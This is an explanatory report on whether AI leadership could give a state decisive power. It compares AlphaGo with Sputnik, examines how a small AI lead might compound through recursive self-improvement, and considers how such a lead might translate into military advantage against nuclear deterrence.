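# Why states treat leadership in AI as decisive, and whether AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment"

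## What do "AI leadership" and "Sputnik moment" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, recognising faces, writing software or playing a board game well. Governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national power. The United States and China have the strongest AI industries, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that many people in the United States now believe the two countries are already in a race. This belief often comes with a story about how the race began. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and this supposedly affected China as the Soviet satellite Sputnik had affected the United States in 1957. Both the belief and the story use terms that have several meanings.

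### AI, AGI and superintelligence

AlphaGo could only play Go. Governments now focus on models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "general-purpose AI".

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Other writers define it differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only that a system match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring this with the tests psychologists give to people, which cover abilities from reading and writing to reaction speed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects such definitions and criticizes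 nearly all of them. It argues that human abilities are not general, that the word "cognitive" leaves out physical skills such as walking, and that a definition is of little use if nobody can measure whether a system meets it. These disagreements matter for any talk of a race, because two governments that define AGI differently may also disagree about who has achieved it.

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would be far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Many leaders of the top AI companies expect "scaling laws" to continue to hold, meaning that performance will keep rising at a predictable rate as developers use more computing power and data and build larger models. The foreign-policy scholar Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though he adds that other researchers are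 more sceptical. Even after AGI is achieved, the step to superintelligence might be slow enough for states and societies to adjust.

### Leading in what, and with what result?

AI leadership can mean being ahead of other states in building AI, in using it, or in both. The United States is well ahead in building it, according to Segal's figures. In 2024 it had forty notable models, compared with China's fifteen and Europe's three. In May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, compared with China's 15 per cent. Talent is less one-sided, because the United States attracts the best researchers but China trains close to half of them.

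None of these numbers measures how widely AI is used. A country could build few models of its own and still gain a great deal if its factories, hospitals and armed forces adopt AI quickly. Segal reports that India, Japan, South Korea and others hope this spread, known as diffusion, will matter at least as much as invention. There is also some doubt about whether the lead belongs to a state at all, since "America leads" largely means that a few American companies lead. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

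When people say that AI leadership brings power, they may be making any of three claims, and these differ enormously in strength.

The modest claim is that AI makes a state somewhat richer and stronger, as good ports or schools do. This is hard to dispute. It gives a government a reason to want AI but little reason to fear a neighbour's progress, since both countries can grow richer at the same time.

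The electricity claim is that AI will shift the balance of power among states, as electricity or computing did. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI to electricity as a source of military transformation. On this view, a state that adopts AI late or badly loses ground to others, perhaps for decades, but it remains a power and can recover. Gregory Allen made this kind of claim in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, published a few months after China's 2017 AI plan. He warned Americans that their technological supremacy was at risk, an argument that does not depend on superintelligence. His evidence was speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, face recognition on the streets of Shenzhen, and test sites that might serve both self-driving luxury cars and self-driving tanks.

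The domination claim holds that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the holder might use threats or military action to stop every other AI programme and so make its own lead permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says, in the terms of international relations, that a decisive advantage could replace "anarchy", the absence of any authority above states, with hierarchy. If the domination claim is correct, coming second is worth very little. Many people doubt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such an advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose, partly because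 slow progress in robotics would hold back the manufacture of new weapons, and partly because rival states could steal the models.

A good deal of confusion comes from using evidence for one of these claims to support another. A study in which AI raises office productivity supports the modest claim but not the domination claim. Likewise, dismissing superintelligence as fantasy does not answer Allen's argument. Segal's essay shows how the electricity claim could become a stronger one. If frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of money, energy and computing power, and can also help build their own successors, the leaders may pull so far ahead that followers never catch up. Both conditions are very uncertain, and each needs a separate argument.

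### October 1957

Sputnik 1, the world's first artificial satellite, was launched by the Soviet Union from Kazakhstan on 4 October 1957. It was an aluminium sphere with four antennas, measured 22 inches (56 cm) across and weighed about 184 pounds (84 kg). It did little except circle the earth every 96 minutes and emit a radio beep. According to NASA's *Sputnik Night*, it had already passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, when Radio Moscow announced the launch.

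The launch should not have been a complete surprise, because both countries had said they would put up satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The American entry, Project Vanguard, was late and over budget, and its first satellite was to weigh 3.5 pounds. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, and people who understood rockets worried most about that difference. An American military official at a congress in Barcelona said that 18 pounds would put the Soviets ahead, but "if it weighs 180 pounds, I'm scared!" A rocket that could lift 184 pounds into orbit looked able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957.

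President Eisenhower appeared calm. He told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. He also had a reason for calm that he could not give in public. As NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* recounts, Sputnik had crossed many borders without diplomatic protest, which set a precedent his administration wanted for its own future spy satellites. The officials he called together after the launch were not much impressed by the science, but they worried about growing Soviet competition in high technology, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives.

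The public reacted differently, though accounts vary on how fast. In *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, the historian Roger Launius writes that "hysteria" is the only fitting word for the mood on 5 October. NASA's history describes the furore building over several days. But in Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments*, Launius dates the full alarm to two months later, after two more setbacks. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog. On 6 December, with the press invited to watch, a Vanguard rocket rose about three feet and disintegrated in flames. The slower version seems more believable, since Washington made all its large decisions after that winter had begun.

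Party politics added to the alarm. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, later recalled a "profound shock" at the thought that another nation might overtake the United States in technology. He also saw a political opportunity, because Republicans had spent years accusing Democrats of weakness towards communism, and now a Republican president seemed to have let the Soviets win. Johnson opened hearings on American defence and space programmes on 25 November.

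The government responded quickly. An Army team launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. A week later the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). DARPA's *The Sputnik Surprise* describes the agency's task as keeping technological superiority in American hands. In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA, which opened on 1 October. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for better teaching in math, science and foreign languages and set up the first federal student loans, according to Annenberg Classroom's *National Defense Education Act Targets Math, Science, Foreign Language*. The funding continued for years, and by 1966 NASA was spending 4.4 per cent of the federal budget, according to the history magazine Distillations.

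Much of this was already planned or under way before Sputnik. Explorer came from an Army plan that had earlier failed to win approval. NASA grew out of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915 that had been moving into space research for some years. Congress was already considering an education bill when Stewart McClure, the clerk of a Senate committee, suggested that it might pass more easily if presented as a defence measure. The Senate Historical Office's *Stewart E. McClure* traces the Act to his memo. Sputnik gave these existing projects money, urgency and a label.

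### The missile gap

Over the next three years, the fear of 1957 also led many Americans to the badly mistaken belief that there was a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that would soon leave the United States exposed. Critics of the administration used the supposed gap in the 1960 presidential election, which, as the State Department's *Sputnik, 1957* notes, John F. Kennedy won against Eisenhower's vice president.

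The secret estimates behind the belief are now public. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a 1968 review of them by Howard Stoertz, an intelligence official. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960, the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 launchers. In September 1961, with much better evidence, the agencies put the number at 10 to 25, which Stoertz says was still somewhat high. The 1957 figure was at least twenty times too large. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a history published by the CIA, concludes that the United States was in fact ahead in missile programmes.

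The Soviet Union had a working rocket, and the analysts were right that it could build a big missile force. But they also assumed that Moscow must place a high value on one, and so wrongly concluded that it was probably building one. When they found no firm evidence of missile sites, they attributed this to Soviet secrecy, which was severe, and kept their estimate high. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting. The September 1961 estimate, now public as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, judged that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The R-7, the missile whose power Sputnik had demonstrated, made a poor weapon, and only four were ever deployed as ICBMs, according to NASA.

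Some of the danger was real. The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Western Europe, and projected that the ICBM force would grow from late 1962. US Air Force intelligence dissented from the corrected estimate, holding that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 two years later.

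### What the comparison asserts

According to Allen, Sputnik had its effect because it showed Americans at the same moment that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. Someone who calls a new event a "Sputnik moment" is claiming that a rival is ahead in a vital field, and usually also demanding that the state mobilise.

Some of these points can hold without the others, as happened in 1957. The Soviet Union was ahead in putting heavy objects into orbit but not in missiles ready to fire, and public debate came to treat the first lead as if it were the second. The field was clearly vital, given what missiles and spy satellites became. But the demand to mobilise does not follow from the other two points, because a state may already be doing enough, or may spend the extra money badly. Eisenhower thought his programmes were on course. He underrated Sputnik's psychological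 effect, but he was closer to the truth about the missiles than his critics. The mobilisation he reluctantly approved produced NASA, ARPA and a generation of better-funded science students. It also included, by Bird and Bird's count, new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, when nobody in Washington knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

"Sputnik moment" has two uses that are easy to confuse. The first is a historical claim that a particular shock caused a particular country to act. The investor Kai-Fu Lee uses it this way in *AI Superpowers* (2018), where AlphaGo's victories are China's Sputnik moment. The second is a call to action, usually with a request for funding. Allen uses the phrase both ways in one article, telling his readers that China has had its Sputnik moment and that the United States needs a comparable surge of focus and funding.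 The historical claim can be tested against evidence. For AlphaGo, it requires that people in China saw the matches, that they concluded their country was behind in something vital, and that the state then did things it would not otherwise have done. The story of McClure's education bill is a reason to be careful about the last condition, since a government may have made its plans before the shock.

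### Dates to keep in mind

- March 2016: AlphaGo beats the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.
- May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, China's leading player.
- July 2017: China's State Council releases its national AI plan.
- September 2017: Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, says that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek releases a model that some Americans call a Sputnik moment for their own country.
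- September 2026: the United States and China agree to hold talks on AI, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

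## How could a small lead in AI become a large one?

The belief that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others assumes that a small lead in building AI would grow into a very large one, and that the leading state could turn that large lead into power. This section examines the first assumption, so "leadership" here means being ahead in building AI, regardless of how the AI is used.

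In most technologies, leads shrink because rivals buy the product, hire the engineers and copy the design. People who expect AI to be different usually argue that AI can do AI research, so whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest.

### Good, Bostrom and Aschenbrenner

The idea dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His passage, quoted in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a single machine without competitors and does not mention rival states.

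In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered how a lead would affect competing projects. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a series of reading notes on the book, summarises his reasoning. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next one. Whether such a gap matters depends on how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, which Bostrom calls the "takeoff". As *Superintelligence 6* explains, a slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one perhaps only minutes. A follower two years behind stays in contention throughout a takeoff that lasts decades, but if the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Bostrom also thought that the leader might win even if the second project had begun its own takeoff,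 because progress would be accelerating and a project that starts slightly later can still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays that reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. His best-known claim is that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time. He makes this claim only for a rapid intelligence explosion. Elsewhere in the same essay he mentions a lead of one, two or three years.

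*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a bolder version, in which any gap "could only grow" once AI does most AI research, so even a tiny lead at that moment becomes insurmountable. It also cites similar statements from the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage. In a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

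### What six months are worth

Suppose the leader's AI capability doubles every T months, and a follower goes through the same stages L months later. At any moment the leader's capability has doubled L/T more times than the follower's, so it is 2^(L/T) times as great.

| Doubling time (T) | Value of a two-month lead | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
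| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |

"Capability" is an abstract quantity here. Being 64 times as capable doesn't mean having 64 times the wealth or military strength, and nobody knows how much of either a given gain in capability would bring.

The table supports Aschenbrenner to a degree, because the same six-month lead gives a far larger advantage when progress is fast. But the ratio between leader and rival stays the same for as long as T does. A leader whose AI doubles every month, with a rival six months behind, is 64 times ahead at the start and still 64 times ahead five years later. Similarly, if two savers earn the same rate of interest, the difference between their accounts keeps growing but the ratio doesn't change. In 2014, Grace asked her readers why they would expect intelligence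 to explode when money, which can also be invested to make more money, merely grows at a steady rate.

The ratio grows only if T keeps falling. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on, with the follower six months behind. The leader's capability is 1.4 times the follower's after a year, twice after eighteen months, and nearly five times after twenty-two and a half months. The doubling times add up to 24 months, when the leader's capability would be infinite, so the pattern must break down before then.

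Even in this case, the follower reaches every level the leader reached, only six months later. If AI capability has a ceiling, both eventually reach it, and the ratio of their capabilities falls back to one. So an intelligence explosion is not enough to support the claim that a gap can only grow. The leader must also use its six months in front to stop the follower, or something must make the follower take longer than the leader did to make the same progress.

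### Is AI research feeding on itself?

Whether T will keep falling is partly an empirical question, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to answer in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

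Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI can help find better algorithms. There is also a direct effect, because past discoveries may open the way to new ones or may simply use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another, and combine them:

E = s + (r × c)

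Here s is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of discovery, r is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, all assuming a fixed number of human researchers and chips. If E is below 1, growth slows and fizzles out. If E is exactly 1, growth is steady, which is the case of a constant T. If E is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, which the paper calls "self-sustaining acceleration". It reserves "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

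Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Even if machines do all the research, progress could still slow down if discoveries get harder to make faster than the machines get better at making them. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, s is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more research effort. AI has to make up the difference through r and c.

How far the total is above 1 also matters. With E at a constant 1.1, each doubling would take about 7 per cent less time than the last. Doubling times would take about seven and a half years to fall from twelve months to six, and over that period the value of a six-month lead would rise from 1.4 times to 2 times. Growth would eventually become explosive, but for years the acceleration would do little for the leader. A lead of a few months can be decisive only if the feedback is much stronger than the minimum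 or the doublings are already very short.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research organisation Epoch AI, and calculate that the loops would sustain themselves if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, they put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. But they think the loops are getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

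The paper itself describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the gap between 9 and 15 is too small to be reassuring. The inputs are also poor. Two estimates of yearly algorithmic progress across the whole training process are 3.5 times and 10 times, and there is no public figure for how much computing power companies use to run AI models that do research. The paper lists numbers that companies could publish to settle the matter. It seems a little odd that these are still unpublished when so much national strategy depends on the answer.

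Progress has sped up on at least one measure. METR, where Cunningham works, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a more recent doubling time of about four months. Either an early intelligence explosion or a spending boom would look like this. By the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. To be self-sustaining, the acceleration would have to continue after those inputs stopped growing.

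*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. This forecast deserves less weight than even a rough measurement, because it concerns machines that didn't exist when the experts answered.

### Chips, experiments and data

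Even a brilliant AI researcher needs computing power to test ideas. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work that never reached a public product, and only about 10 per cent went into the final training of models, according to an estimate in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. If good ideas are of little use without chips to test them, a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. An attempt to measure how far researchers and experimental computing can substitute for each other was inconclusive. Good data may also run short, although some researchers think that most new algorithms ease the shortage by getting more out of the same data.

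Another possibility is a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up some parts of the work and then stalls. If a piece of low-level code uses half of what a chip can do, AI might improve it very quickly, but it can at most double the code's speed. After that, the parts of the work that AI can't yet improve limit further progress. Progress is likely to be quickest where a computer can easily check the result. A new kind of model is harder to check than a change that makes an existing one run faster.

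*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* suggests, however, that AI could relieve the shortage of chips by speeding up their design and production. There is also a financial loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already inside individual companies, though they expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly than the software one. New factories and power stations take time to build, even when they are designed well.

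These bottlenecks make an explosion less likely, which weakens the case that a country's lead of a few months could be decisive. But they also make chips more important relative to ideas, and chips are much harder to copy. If the pace of progress depends mainly on computing power, a country with several times as much of it as its rival could pull ahead steadily without any explosion, because the rival would take longer to make the same advances.

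### How followers keep up

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, thought the burden of proof lay with Bostrom, because new technologies normally spread through the whole world or, in wartime, at least through a coalition of countries. A small group with a technical advantage still does less research than everyone else put together, so the others overtake it. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

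The figure is less reassuring when applied to countries. Reaching ten trillion dollars from one billion takes a 10,000-fold increase. Reaching it from the roughly $109 billion of American private investment in 2024 takes only about a hundredfold increase, though that money belongs to many companies rather than to the state. Grace notes that AI systems could together surpass the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because different parties would control different copies. She adds that this is the usual outcome with new technologies.

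Published research also helps followers. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences are in computing power and data. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and staff and interns carried ideas from one company to another. But copying takes time, effort and skill, which is one reason companies do original research even when they could read other people's. An inventor may therefore be the only one using its discovery for a while even if it publishes everything, and a laboratory that stopped publishing would keep its lead for longer.

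A follower can also learn from a competitor's finished model through "distillation", by training its own model on that model's answers. It can often get these simply by paying for access. *Against racing to AGI* argues that, because of distillation and the diminishing returns from extra computing power and data, the frontier gets harder to push forward while catching up stays comparatively cheap. But the paper adds that the leader could escape diminishing returns and open up a substantial gap if future AI keeps finding more efficient ways to train its successors and those gains don't themselves diminish.

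Recent history mostly suggests that followers can catch up. Aschenbrenner himself recalls that OpenAI looked far ahead of Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but that Google was a very serious competitor a year and a half later. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American limits on chip exports to China. *Decisive Economic Advantage* warns against reading too much into this, since a country can catch up in models without catching up in what it earns from them. None of these cases involved AI that did most of its own research, so they are good evidence about today's competition but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion.

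A rival could also steal a trained model. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for the training. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale for the security of AI companies, on which a company at the top level could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to get them to four or five.

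Aschenbrenner is as pessimistic about this as his critics. He wrote in 2024 that China could infiltrate American laboratories with almost no difficulty, and that the United States was on course to lose its whole advantage in algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as having ten or even a hundred times the computing power. He thought the theft of an automated researcher would be worse still, because China could then start its own intelligence explosion and, if it took less care, finish first. He concluded that the laboratories must lock down. His account implies that a lead of months is decisive only if the leading country can keep its research secret.

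Each theft of the leader's model would reset a rival's lag. With one-month doublings, a rival that stole a fresh copy every three months and could use it immediately would never be more than eight times behind, compared with 64 times for a rival six months behind. It would also need the chips to run the model on a large scale and people who could improve it. If the explosion took only a few weeks, there might not be time for another theft.

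In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical analogies that one side could become dominant even if AI progressed gradually. He presented this as at best one argument among many, and after criticism, notably from Christiano, he said he would write a significantly improved version.

### The gap in 2026

The measured gaps are short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute put Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If capability doubles about every four months, as in the institute's reading of METR's measure, a lag of four to seven months would make the leading models roughly 2 to 3.4 times as capable as those behind them. The lags and the doubling time come from different measures, so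 this gives only the order of magnitude.

These figures may understate the lead because they cover only models that developers have released. A company that keeps its best system for internal research could be further ahead than outsiders can tell, and an intelligence explosion would begin with such a system. But open models are only some of the followers, and a rival's best closed model could be closer. The years named in Anthropic's pitch deck have arrived and the followers are still not far behind, though the prediction was about later cycles and could yet come true.

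### How many levels ahead?

Even a growing lead may not be large enough to be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether there is a particular level of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone at the level below, as people who favour racing tend to imagine. Development may be continuous, and a state might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. An AI that could overwhelm a country with today's systems might be unable to overwhelm one whose systems are only slightly less advanced than itself.

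The levels in this example are illustrative, and the paper doesn't say how big each one is. But if each is a doubling, a leader six months ahead would have to double its capability every twelve days to be fifteen levels in front, and a leader four months ahead would have to do so every eight days. No current trend is close to that fast. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require such rapid growth, because he thinks the step from roughly human-level to clearly superhuman AI might be enough to make a lead decisive, perhaps through hacking alone and before the new systems were in wide use. The disagreement is then about whether such a threshold exists, which depends on what a superhuman system could do to an opponent with a nearly human-level one, not on doubling times.

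## How could a lead in AI become power over other states?

A country that is well ahead in building AI has, at first, only better software than its rivals. To dominate them, it must turn that software into something they can neither match nor withstand. Strategists have proposed several ways to do this, which differ considerably in how long they would take and how a rival could respond.

### The American atomic monopoly

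At its most extreme, a lead in AI could become what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination. That is a very demanding standard, but his definition doesn't specify where the advantage comes from, so money and allies count as well as weapons. A state that used such an advantage fully would create what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

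Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. The blogger pimpale includes both in the definition in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, because a weapon that a government would never use gives it little control over anyone. Under this definition, the holder must be able to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology than its own, must plausibly have the political will to do so, and must be able to keep advancing itself. Some writers consider a smaller result. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, discusses whether China's ruling party would fall, or China would cease to be a great power, if the United States alone had superintelligence. It argues that this depends on the size of the capability gap, and that getting superintelligence a week earlier would not be enough.

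The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. Readers of Katja Grace's notes on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the United States could have used it to dominate the world. One thought it could have, by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this, but the second reader seems right about the first year or two, when the United States had few bombs and its aircraft would have had to get past Soviet air defences.

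The United States did not try to turn its early lead in nuclear weapons into control over other states. Several senior officers argued for a "preventive war" before the Soviet Union could strike back, as pimpale recounts, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower objected that there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The United States did propose to put atomic energy under international control, but according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that America's friends could easily outvote him. In the same account, Bostrom thinks an AI would not share many of the inhibitions that keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage, such as their reluctance to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. But people would still be in charge of a state that controls its superintelligence,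 so the American restraint of the 1940s remains relevant to what a government would do.

The end of the nuclear monopoly was also easy to detect. American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test, although some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. A breakthrough in AI would probably leave no such trace. A rival might therefore not learn that it was behind until it was too late to respond, and a leader might not realize that its monopoly had ended.

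### Faster weapons development

Aschenbrenner begins his military argument in *Situational Awareness* with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, and had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, reconnaissance and tank sights that worked at night. He argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

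The arithmetic is roughly right. A century of progress in ten years is ten years of progress a year, so a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years of progress at the old rate. A six-month lead equals only five years, much less than the coalition had. The measured gaps between leading and following models are now months, so the Gulf War comparison applies only if the lead grows first.

It also requires new designs to reach the battlefield about as fast as AI produces them. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, somebody would still have to build the factories, set up the production processes and make many small decisions about which people and organisations would disagree. An armed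 force would then have to learn to fight with the swarm, which would take many more decisions. Some weapons also need physical experiments that reasoning can't replace. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply quickly and shorten this process, though he admits that many frictions could slow it down. He forecasts that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", but a rival could use those years to copy the weapon, steal the design or work out a counter.

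The rival might even know what to prepare for. Early superintelligence, pimpale suggests, will probably develop weapons that engineers can already foresee before anything wholly new, much as H. G. Wells foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. Better weapons also do not always help the side that wants to expand. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting would find them. He accepts that early users can make limited gains, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

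### Cyber operations

A lead of months could matter most in cyberattacks, because software doesn't have to be built in factories. Aschenbrenner thinks hacking alone might be decisive, which would require the attacker to reach critical systems and keep them disabled long enough to exploit the damage.

Fearon thinks the damage from a cyberattack would usually be temporary. A state that knocked out a rival's command and communications would have to follow up with a physical attack, or bring down the government, before the rival repaired them. Nuclear forces are already significantly separated from outside networks, and their owners could isolate them much more rigorously. Where they must use radio, they could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. Two guests on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast are somewhat more worried. They think cyber operations are perhaps the most plausible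 way to cut leaders off from their weapons, since a bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from AI-guided strikes while the networks that connect it to the missiles are not. But they add that an attacker can't test its malware on the real target, so it can hardly be sure the malware will work when needed.

Fearon is also least confident about this point. A country that could find every hostile intrusion into its own networks while disabling its rival's networks could greatly strengthen a conventional attack in the short run, but he says he doesn't know whether that is realistic. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could be sure that its own equipment would work in a crisis, which he thinks might make them slightly less inclined to start a war.

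### Getting past nuclear deterrence

No state can dominate a great power that can still destroy its cities. A country with a secure "second strike" has enough nuclear weapons in submarines, on mobile launchers or in other protected places to retaliate after any attack. When two countries both have this, each can destroy the other's cities even if it is attacked first, a condition known as mutual assured destruction.

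Supporters of the domination claim generally accept that the leader would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state in control of a superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly on power", meaning complete power to shape the world's fate. It adds that this probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which it calls "a high bar". It argues that several "superweapons" might meet that bar, using the term for feasible technological advances that would call nuclear deterrence between states into question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also accepts that a decisive advantage is possible in theory, according to pimpale's summary, but focuses mainly on what rivals would do to prevent one.

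Deterrence could fail if a country's leaders were unable or unwilling to order retaliation, if its weapons did not survive the first strike, or if the attacker could withstand the retaliation. Most discussion of AI concerns whether the weapons would survive and how well the attacker could defend itself.

Aschenbrenner believes that better sensors and analysis could find even the quietest submarines, and that millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces on the ground. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a more modest version. Drones could constantly watch mobile missile launchers while algorithms combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors laid in advance in narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could give early warning of a passing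 missile submarine. An American naval research programme, Task Force Ocean, has already tried to use machine learning for tracking at sea. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical.

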